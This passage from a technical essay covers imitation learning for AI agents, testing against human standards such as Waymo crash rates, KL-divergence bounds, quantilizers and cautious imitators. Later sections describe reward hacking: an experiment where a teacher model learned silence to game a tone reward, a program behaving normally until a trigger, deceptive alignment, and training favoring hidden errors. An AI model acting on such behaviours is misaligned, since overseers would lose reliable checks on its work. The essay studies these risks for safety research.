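| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes after recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

The shortest recordings gave the worst results. Students trained on them tended to stop too early, and they had seen less of how the teacher handled problems late in a task. We would expect this from the theory when the recordings don't cover the whole task. Successful recoveries were more common among students trained on longer recordings, so plain behavior cloning can teach some recovery if the teacher makes mistakes and repairs them.

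But the student trained on the longest recordings, at 16,000 tokens, solved fewer tasks than the one trained on 12,000. Its successful runs were also longer, averaging 12.7 rounds of interaction compared with 10.8. Dang and colleagues think it had learned to keep going when it should have stopped. They attribute the result to a tradeoff in which longer recordings show more of the task, but the later situations vary so much that the student sees few examples of each kind.

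They then tried training in two stages. The student first learned from the early parts of the recordings, then only from those later parts to which it already gave a high probability. At 16,000 tokens, this increased successful attempts from 110 to 126. With only half of the long recordings, the student still succeeded 122 times, and training took 23 percent less time. The method also helped on two other sets of terminal tasks. But these results all come from one student model, and 12,000 tokens may not be the best length for a larger one.

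Selecting recordings this way also gives the student an unrepresentative sample of the teacher's work, because it overrepresents the later parts that the student could already predict easily. This can make the student more capable but less like the teacher in unusual situations.

### When the student writes and a stronger model corrects

Suppose a student model breaks a configuration file with its eighth command. If the teacher would never have made that mistake, recordings of the teacher don't show how to repair the file, however long they are. On-policy distillation and on-policy expert corrections address this by letting the student act during data collection, as DAgger does.

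| Method | Who acts | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Teacher | The teacher's actions |
| DAgger | Mostly the student | The demonstrator's action in each situation |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for each token |
| On-policy expert corrections | Student first, then teacher | The teacher's actions after it takes over |

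In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the task, and the teacher then gives a probability for each possible next token at every position in the student's text, without choosing any. A common training loss is the KL divergence of the student relative to the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.001, that token contributes ln(200), or about 5.3. If both gave it 0.2, it contributes nothing. The training data therefore includes the broken configuration file, along with the teacher's probabilities for what to do next.

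Summed over a whole run, this loss is the KL divergence of the student relative to the teacher, which penalizes actions the teacher would never take. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the divergence of the teacher relative to the student. When the teacher is a human, a developer can't calculate the first divergence, because a person can say what they would do next but can't give an exact probability for every alternative.

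In on-policy expert corrections, the student works alone up to some point, and then the teacher takes over and finishes the task. Training uses the teacher's part, which starts from the student's mistakes, and doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher takes over after the eighth command, it has to find and repair the broken file, and the student learns from the whole repair. The developer can check whether the task succeeded before training on the recording. But each run has only one takeover, and after it the teacher's actions determine which situations come up. DAgger instead collects the teacher's answer at every step the student takes.

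Both methods depend on how well the teacher performs in situations it would have avoided itself. When the student's earlier mistakes are in its context, a teacher prone to self-conditioning might assign high probabilities to further mistakes, and distillation would then train the student to make them.

Using a model as the teacher makes it affordable to label every token, which would be impractical with clerks, but it brings the student close to another model instead of to people. If the student's distribution over whole runs is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the teacher's, and the teacher's is within 0.05 of the clerks', then the student's is within 0.10 of the clerks'. Distillation can reduce the distance between student and teacher, but a developer has to compare the teacher with people to learn the distance between teacher and clerks.

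## Deployed systems and tests against a human standard

When regulators decide whether driving software can take over from a person, they look mainly at whether it crashes where a careful driver wouldn't have. Researchers compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Both comparisons concern outcomes and don't prescribe most individual actions, such as exactly how the software turns the wheel.

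### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, which took effect in January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record (2020), applied up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where it gives no specific rule, the original text (in the copy published by Lexploria) requires the car to limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

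The regulation's guidance defines this phrase by calculating what a model driver would do. When another car cuts in, the model driver notices once that car is 37.5 cm from the center of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to react, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver's own car travels about 19 meters before the braking starts. The automated car has to avoid any collision this driver would have avoided, and any other collision counts as unpreventable.

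A car passes if it brakes a second earlier than the model driver, even though it acts differently. The model is also crude, because its driver either does nothing or brakes fully, while a defensive driver sees the other car drifting and eases off the accelerator. An automated car could match the model and still hit someone a good driver would have avoided. The regulation addresses part of this problem with separate rules, including a minimum following distance of 26.7 meters at 60 km/h and a general requirement to anticipate what other road users will do.

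The calculation is possible because a cut-in lasts a few seconds and depends on a few speeds and distances. It is of little use for judging errors that build up over an hour, and nobody has a comparable formula for how a careful clerk would act.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving in general, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Proposed guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats that driver as a general concept, with no single formula, and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. A record of the forum's March meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, describes the draft as relying less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring in use and on safety cases, which are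 structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates. The table gives crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. The first two rows come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that covers 2021 to 2024. The other rows come from Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which covers data through June 2026.

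| Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| 50 million | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
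| 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in the last three rows follow from Waymo's crash counts if we treat the human rate as exact. The last row is based on three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Companies have had to report minor crashes that people don't report to the police, so a raw count would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues read every incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, 22 percent met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers included the doubtful cases among the crashes that met the standard, which makes Waymo look worse.

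The human rate is harder to settle. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's cars had 0.67, which is 90 percent below Waymo's benchmark and 47 percent below the other. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report, but that only multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area. This weighting is reasonable, since dense streets have more crashes. Still, the choice of benchmark changes the San Francisco result far more than the narrow intervals in the table suggest.

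Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Swiss Re answered the objection about old cars in an insurance study of 25.3 million miles, carried out with Waymo. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 percent below those for all human-driven cars and 90 percent below those for recent models, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

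The point about distracted drivers is still valid. Teoh and colleagues write that their benchmark shows how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive. Before releasing new software, Waymo compares the software's collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. So the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do is strong, but it doesn't by itself establish that they meet the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver.

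The remaining crashes also differ from human ones. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 39 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8 percent of Waymo's, while the share of front-to-rear collisions is 17 percent for human drivers and 48 percent for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which studies this mix, explains that a crash type's share shrinks when its rate falls by more than the overall crash rate. In Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent, according to *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*. A standard that rewarded closeness to human crash patterns would penalize the car for this improvement.

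### What developers added to cloned policies

Waymo's figures cover its whole service, including remote staff who can advise a car, so they don't measure behavior cloning alone. Developers who deployed cloned policies on real roads and robots have generally had to supplement the recordings.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), NVIDIA engineers described a steering network and warned that a network trained only on a human driver's data would slowly drift off the road. Like ALVINN's developer, they added shifted views, using two extra cameras and image-warping software, and paired each view with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. In simulation, the engineers counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving. At that rate,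 98 percent would mean an intervention every five minutes.

Waymo researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2018 with *ChauffeurNet*, a policy that planned a path from a map-like picture of the surroundings. They found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for pure cloning. They added synthetic recoveries by moving a point on the recorded path by up to half a meter, turning the car's heading, and fitting a smooth route back to the original path. Some of these recoveries involved collisions or left the road, so the researchers also penalized those outcomes directly, which meant the policy was no longer trained only to imitate people.

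*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how engineers at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, let the policy drive in simulations built from recorded trips instead of choosing the shifts in advance. One simulator warps the recorded video to match the car's new position. Its visual flaws depend on how far the car has strayed, so a network can learn to steer by them, though they won't exist on the road. The other is a learned model that generates the next images in response to the policy's actions. The engineers tested policies trained in each simulator in a working driver-assistance system.

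Robot developers can collect corrections from operators instead. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a policy for jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. As in human-gated DAgger, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and training uses these corrections along with the robot's own successes and failures. The company reported that the full method roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because the method also trains the policy to favor actions that a second model rates as more useful than usual.

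### Counting failures in a finished policy

A developer can also skip the comparison of actions and run the finished policy many times. If it fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is about 5 percent. After n runs without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If 3,000 test invoices produce no deleted ledger, the upper limit is about one deletion in 1,000 runs.

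Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts 16 hours, that is 48 million hours, or about five and a half years for 1,000 copies of the agent running nonstop. If exactly one run fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs instead. The amount of testing required is the main reason to want a bound derived from closeness to human behavior.

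The classic version of this calculation is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

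Waymo has now driven nearly that far. But the calculation requires miles without a death, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant comparison. The IIHS data show why smaller samples are inconclusive. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but at the human rate they would have had only about 1.1. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of also having none.

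*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Joseph Vincent and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate such limits for robots. The method gives a lower limit on a cloned policy's performance from as few real runs as possible, for both pass-or-fail tasks and tasks with graded scores. Typical robot experiments give loose limits. The robot that tipped a pill out of a bottle succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, or 90 percent, but a standard exact calculation establishes only that its success rate is above about 72 percent. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of 14 percent.

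Showing that a policy is bad takes much less testing than showing that it is good. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. To show that its crash rate was no higher than the human rate, a planner would have to drive about 1.6 million miles in the same simulator without a crash. That result would apply only to the planner, because the simulator gave it the exact position of every other vehicle.

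### What a clean record assumes

Scoring these tests doesn't require a theory of how errors compound, or any assumptions about recoverability, realizability or the growth of error with T. If the office agent opens the wrong account at step 12 and pays the wrong supplier, the run counts as a failure, but if it notices the mistake and goes back, the run counts as a success.

But someone has to define what counts as a failure. That is fairly easy for a car crash, although Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that summary figures can play down traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. If the office agent forges an approval, that counts as a success unless the company thought to check for forgery. Much of the appeal of the closeness standard was that nobody would have to list the possible failures.

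The runs must also be independent. GPT-5 succeeded every time on some of METR's tasks and failed every time on others, so repeating a task can add very little information. Suppose a company tests its agent on 100 randomly chosen invoices, 30 times each, without a failure. If the result depends only on the invoice, the 3,000 runs give no more information than 100 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

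Tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. If fraudulent invoices are ten times as common after deployment as in the tests, and the agent fails only on those, its failure rate will be ten times as high. The runs must last as long as the real job. A thousand one-day runs without errors, each started with empty notes, don't test how an agent performs when it keeps its notes for a month. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo hasn't yet driven.

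Finally, the policy has to stay the same, which conflicts with correcting it after deployment. Every correction produces a new policy, and the old test runs are direct evidence only about the previous one. Waymo combines miles from many software releases because each release alone would have too little data. Its total rose by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a release that the whole fleet used for eight weeks would cover about 31 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes in the IIHS data would have about an even chance of having none. Waymo therefore decides whether each release is safe enough before deployment, using simulations, other tests and a safety case, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

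## What closeness to human behavior guarantees about rare disasters

Suppose the company's agent takes on a longer job, the month-end closing of the accounts, which takes 10,000 steps. Clerks doing this job destroy the ledger in one run in a million. The company wants to know how closely the agent must match the clerks to conclude that the agent will also rarely destroy the ledger.

What closeness guarantees about rare disasters depends on whether it limits the difference between the human's and the imitator's probabilities or their ratio. Cohen and colleagues argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a rise in an event's probability from 1 to 2 percent should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent, although each adds about one percentage point. People tolerate many events that happen 1 percent of the time, but they keep devastating ones rarer than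 that. If people never cause some event, they may have an extremely good reason. Suppose the company will accept at most two destroyed ledgers per million runs, and the human rate is one per million. That limit is a ratio of two and a difference of one in a million.

### One disagreement in ten billion steps

If the per-step error is ε, the agent's chance of destroying the ledger over T steps exceeds the clerks' by at most Tε. To guarantee an excess of at most one in a million over 10,000 steps, ε must be at most 10⁻¹⁰, or one disagreement in ten billion steps. By the 3/n rule, confirming this takes about 3 million recorded runs in which the agent never disagrees with the clerk. At ten seconds a step, recording them would take about 42,000 years of full-time work.

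The company could also test the finished agent directly by running it and counting destroyed ledgers. About 1.5 million runs with no ledger destroyed would show a rate below two in a million. For a disaster the company can name, this test needs fewer trials, and harmless disagreements don't count against the agent. But the 3 million matching recordings would put an upper limit on the excess risk of every disaster at once, including those nobody thought to list, and the agent's actions would never take effect during the test.

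Total variation distance over whole runs works the same way, since the agent's risk can exceed the clerks' by at most that distance. At a distance of 0.01, the agent could still destroy the ledger in 1 percent of runs, 10,000 times as often as the clerks.

The log-loss theorem instead bounds the excess risk of a single bad event using the number of recordings, N. The bound is 8 log(2|Π|/δ)/N, where |Π| is the number of policies to choose from and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Suppose the company chooses among 2^1000 policies, the number a program with 1,000 on-off settings can represent. Limiting the excess risk to one in a million at 95 percent confidence then takes about 5.6 billion recordings of the full job, or 77 million years of clerks' work.

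That many recordings are enough, but the company may need fewer. The theorem has to cover every set of 2^1000 policies, including sets with policies that behave perfectly except on one rare kind of invoice. If none of the candidates can delete a ledger, the company needs no recordings to rule out a deletion. But if a dangerous policy differs from the clerks only in a situation that comes up in one run in a million, the company needs at least about a million recordings, and there is still a 37 percent chance that a million recordings won't include that situation.

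The figure of 5.6 billion assumes a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the candidates. For demonstrators whose choices are partly random, Foster and colleagues add a term that depends on how much that randomness affects the cost. They prove that this effect is no larger than the variance of a run's total cost, which is about one in a million for a one-in-a-million event. Even so, the added term falls below one in a million only after about 8.4 billion recordings, and the rest of the bound contains an unspecified constant.

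### What a divergence of 10 nats allows

KL divergence adds up over the steps of a run. If it averages 0.001 nats per step (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), it totals 10 nats over 10,000 steps. To turn this total into a limit on the disaster, sort all possible runs into those where the ledger survives and those where it doesn't. Grouping outcomes can't increase the divergence. So if clerks destroy the ledger with probability p, the agent does so with probability x, and the total divergence of the agent relative to the clerks is D, then

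x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

If p is one in a million and D is 10 nats, x can be as high as 0.76. An agent reaches this limit if in 76 percent of runs it behaves exactly as clerks do in the rare runs where they destroy the ledger, and in the rest it behaves exactly as clerks do when they don't destroy it. Each disastrous run gives an observer about 13.5 nats of evidence that the agent, not a clerk, is acting, but the average over all runs is 10.

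Log loss minimizes the divergence of the clerks relative to the agent, which limits the probability of disaster even less. This divergence is an average over what clerks do, and clerks almost never destroy the ledger. If an agent destroys it half the time but otherwise acts like a clerk, each ordinary run is half as likely under the agent as under a clerk, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In general, if the divergence is D, the probability x that the agent destroys the ledger can be as high as about 1 − e^(−D).

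| Total divergence over the run | Highest risk, agent relative to clerks | Highest risk, clerks relative to agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 nats | 76% | over 99.99% |

A cap on the probability ratio, by contrast, limits each risk in proportion to the human rate. Suppose the agent never gives any action more than 1.001 times the probability that a clerk would give it in the same situation. The caps multiply, so over 10,000 steps no run becomes more than 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, times as likely as it is for clerks. The risk to the ledger could still rise from one in a million to 2.2 percent. But an event that clerks cause once in a trillion runs would happen less than once in 40 million, and an event they could never cause would remain impossible.

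To keep the risk to the ledger at or below two in a million, the company would need one of the following limits:

| Measure | Limit for the whole run | Limit per step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disagreement | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| KL divergence, agent relative to clerks | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| KL divergence, clerks relative to agent | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Probability ratio | 2 | 1.00007 |

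No company could confirm any of these limits by watching clerks. One practical advantage of the limit on the ratio is that a developer can build an agent that obeys it relative to a known set of probabilities.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve a stated goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Taylor intended this as a compromise between imitating a person and pursuing the goal without limit.

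Choosing from the top tenth makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody has written down what counts as harm. If the quantilizer chooses among complete plans for the month's accounts, and clerks' own plans would destroy the ledger once in a million runs, the quantilizer's plans would destroy it at most once in 100,000 runs. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm serves the goal better.

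The KL divergence of this quantilizer relative to the clerks is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An agent whose only restriction is to stay within 2.3 nats could destroy the ledger in 20 percent of runs. The quantilizer is much safer at the same divergence because it can't concentrate its departure from human behavior on one rare action.

But the guarantee covers only a single choice. Suppose a company owes money to 20 suppliers, and for each one a clerk tosses a coin to decide whether to pay today or tomorrow. If all 20 payments go out today, the company runs out of cash and collapses. With the clerks deciding, this happens about once in a million times. If the agent's stated goal favors prompt payment, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that decides each payment separately always pays today. The company then always collapses, even though the quantilizer makes each individual choice at most twice as often as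 a clerk would. If the quantilizer instead chooses among complete payment schedules with the same q, collapse is at most twice as likely as it is with the clerks.

An agent can't choose all 10,000 steps in advance, because it doesn't know what suppliers will reply. If it quantilizes each step separately and discards only the worst 0.1 percent of choices, the ratio is about 1.001 per step, which can again compound to a factor of 22,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions with a finite number of possible situations, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. However, it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, while in the payment example the harm comes entirely from the combination of decisions.

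MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. *When to use quantilization* explores the second weakness. Taylor's guarantee suits tasks where the effects missing from the stated goal can only be harmful. If those effects can also be arbitrarily good, an agent might keep the harm that people do and lose the benefits that offset it. In that case, only exact imitation limits how bad the outcome can be. The post leaves open whether any valuable real task meets Taylor's conditions.

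An agent that maximizes a mixture of the stated goal and similarity to people tends to settle on one action. If that action has a large hidden harm, the agent causes it every time. Quantilizers avoid this by choosing at random, so that no action is much more likely than it would be if a person were choosing.

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, so a quantilizer doesn't correct any mistakes in the base. If the company uses a cloned agent as the base, and compounding errors lead the clone to destroy the ledger once in 1,000 runs, choosing from the top tenth could raise the rate to once in 100.

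### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* deals with mistakes by leaving doubtful steps to the demonstrator, here the clerk. It keeps a set of candidate models of the clerk, each weighted by how well it has predicted the clerk's actions. At each step it uses the models with the highest weights, and it includes more of them when a setting called α is smaller. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the step to the clerk with the remaining probability.

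Suppose that on the Harlow Ltd screen, one model gives 99 percent to going back and 1 percent to carrying on, and the other gives the reverse. The lower of the two probabilities is 1 percent for each action, so the imitator takes each action 1 percent of the time and hands the step to a clerk the other 98 percent. On a familiar screen, where both models give 99 percent to the same click, it hands over the step only 1 percent of the time, or less if the models also agree on the other possible clicks.

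Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits when the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate models, one of which is correct. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4 percent of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client ever quit. The method worked as designed when its assumptions held, but three clients with fixed tastes are far simpler than a company's accounts.

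The guarantee depends on the correct model staying among those the imitator consults. If the correct model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. While it remains, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerk does. The imitator also asks the clerk to act with probability θ at a given step, so the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the clerk's. If it asks at 0.1 percent of steps, the cap is 1.001 per step, and over 10,000 steps a sequence of actions can be up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the clerk alone.

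Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often. If its probability of asking at each step is cubed and the results are added up over an unlimited future, the expected total is finite. They also derive a bound on the probability of any bad event, but it is useful only for extraordinarily rare ones. For a one-in-a-million event over 10,000 steps, the bound is above 400,000 even with impossibly favorable values for the other quantities, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator causes less than once in about 10^800 runs. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the result, explains that the guarantee improves as events become rarer, not as time passes.

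If the clerk would never cause an event and the correct model is in the set, the imitator's probability of causing that event is exactly zero, however long the job. This kind of result matters more to an argument about human extinction than a precise limit on lost ledgers does.

The method requires one of the candidate models to be the clerk's actual policy, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that a good approximation would also keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it. The developer must choose α without knowing the weight of the correct model. Consulting many detailed models of a person also takes a lot of computing power. Finally, a clerk must always be available to take over before the next step.

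### When the reference is itself an imitation

Developers who train language models with rewards often penalize KL divergence from a reference model that imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show why closeness to the imitator may not mean closeness to people. If no clerk ever destroys the ledger, an imitator that does so in 0.5 percent of runs can still score well on log loss. An agent that copies this imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the clerks.

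The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator in new situations. The imitator weighs every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations, and each extra bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. One program might describe the clerks' behavior. A second might add an instruction to behave the same way until the first invoice in a new currency arrives, and from then on to do whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the recordings equally well, because no recording contains the new currency. If the added instruction takes k bits, the imitator must give the second program about 2^(−k) times the weight of the first.

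A plain imitator would rarely follow the altered program. But an agent trained for reward can wait for the new currency and then follow that program, for a one-time divergence of about 0.69k nats. After the switch, the imitator also predicts the reward-seeking behavior, so continuing it adds almost no further divergence. More recordings help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

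The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular budget is safe. Its constant includes the length of the code for a search over possible actions, and even 100 bytes of added code (800 bits) would use about 555 nats. A total budget of 10 nats would rule that out, but an allowance of 0.1 nats per step wouldn't, because it adds up to 1,000 nats over 10,000 steps.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens. Mixtral, an open language model, was both the student and the reference. The teacher earned more reward when another model judged the student's replies more positive in tone. When its total divergence from the reference was limited to 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and each silent reply counted as neutral, which earned the teacher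 half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

If people acted this way in one conversation in 22,000, a teacher who always did so would be about 10 nats from them. The researchers doubt that people do it even that often, so the agent was probably farther from people than from the model that imitated them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent.

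Other runs used longer conversations with the same total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The average divergence per step can therefore make a longer task look safer when the agent has used the same budget on one early change and kept to it. The experiments used few training runs and a model from 2023, and the bad behavior was only unhelpful silence. But they show directly that a reward-trained agent can find simple behavior that an imitator rates as more likely than people would.

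Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing reward under such a limit raises the probability of only the highest-reward actions, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. If the highest-reward action is dangerous, the agent raises that action's probability as far as the limit allows.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the reference. If the correct model is in its set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. An agent with a finite divergence then can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Nobody has found an efficient way to approximate this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a simple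 collection of models where a catastrophe is possible. The remedy would also do little to protect the ledger. Clerks occasionally destroy it, so a limit of 10 nats would still allow a 76 percent risk of its destruction.

### Where human behavior stops being a guide

These calculations all compare the agent with what a person would do in the same situation, but some situations have no human precedent. A clerk never has to continue a job from notes left by 300 copies of themselves, or answer 1,000 suppliers in the same minute. The company could show clerks the agent's screen and ask for the next step, but they would be improvising in an unfamiliar job, and what they chose might not be consistent or especially safe.

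Irreversible actions are a separate problem because most theorems about imitation assume that the task restarts, so an agent that ruins one run begins the next with everything restored. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed their imitator for one continuous run because a real company doesn't restart. Correcting mistakes afterward works well only if the task is recoverable, so here the agent has to ask for help before it acts. It asks only when it is unsure, and it won't ask if all its models give high probability to the same wrong action.

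The company also doesn't know how often clerks cause disasters. Three thousand recordings without a lost ledger are consistent with a human rate of one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher than the rate assumed here. The rate also depends on whose behavior the company copies. Suppose one clerk in 10,000 would empty the company's bank account if left alone with it. A perfect imitation of the whole group would do the same in one run in 10,000. Companies keep such losses down with background checks, audits and the threat of prison. A company can't learn how often the agent would steal without these safeguards by copying clerks who work under them.

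Even if the agent matches the clerks exactly, the number of disasters depends on how many runs it does. At ten seconds a step, one clerk could close about 72 sets of monthly accounts a year, so a company with 50 clerks assigned to this work would lose a ledger about once in 280 years. At the same rate per run, 100,000 copies of the agent each completing one run a day would lose about 37 ledgers a year. If the copies only replace clerks at about 10,000 similar companies, society is no worse off. Total harm rises when cheap labor leads companies to do far more of the risky work, or when one failure anywhere can harm everyone.

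Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a clerk approves one in 1,000 fraudulent payments, and the manager who checks the clerk's approvals makes the same error equally often. If their errors are independent, one in a million fraudulent payments goes through. If copies of one agent replace both people, and every forged invoice that fools one copy also fools the other, one in 1,000 goes through. The company's risk is then 1,000 times higher, even though each copy is as reliable as the person it replaced. A test that compares one agent with one person can't detect this increase.

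Finally, many developers continue to train an agent with rewards after it has learned from demonstrations. Any closeness to human behavior that the company established before then applies only to the earlier policy. Reward training also changes how the agent departs from human behavior. A cloned agent's mistakes are mostly accidents, and few accidents destroy a ledger. Reward training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so if a missing ledger prevents the grading program from finding the agent's errors, training will favor runs in which the ledger disappears. The worst cases in the divergence table then become much more relevant.

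### Why ordinary behavior may be much safer than the bounds

These bounds allow for an agent that does the greatest possible damage every time it departs from human behavior. Suppose an office agent disagrees with the clerks on one step in 1,000, or about ten steps per run of 10,000. The bound on its excess risk per run is then 10, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. But if only one disagreement in a million destroys the ledger, the excess risk is about one in 100,000. The real risk depends on how often a disagreement is disastrous, which none of the closeness measures include.

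The factor of 22,000 from the ratio cap is just as extreme. It requires a disaster that builds up over thousands of choices, with the agent slightly more likely than a human to choose the step toward disaster each time. If clerks destroy the ledger by a single mistaken click, which is equally unlikely at every step whatever came before, a cap of 1.001 lets the risk rise by only about 0.1 percent. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, which suggests that behavior unlike a human's can also be safe.

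Cohen and Hutter make the best case for relying on imitation to avoid disasters that no person has ever caused, such as human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, including one about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training and pursues another goal later. They say most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

A program that behaves like the clerks until a new currency appears resembles that worry. Pure imitation has an advantage here because its training doesn't reward the agent for seeking out such a program. If the program takes 100 extra bits to describe, the idealized imitator gives it a weight of about one in 10^30. An agent trained for reward might accept a divergence of about 69 nats from the imitator to follow the program every time. The case for the closeness standard is therefore much stronger for an agent trained only on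 demonstrations than for one later trained toward a goal.

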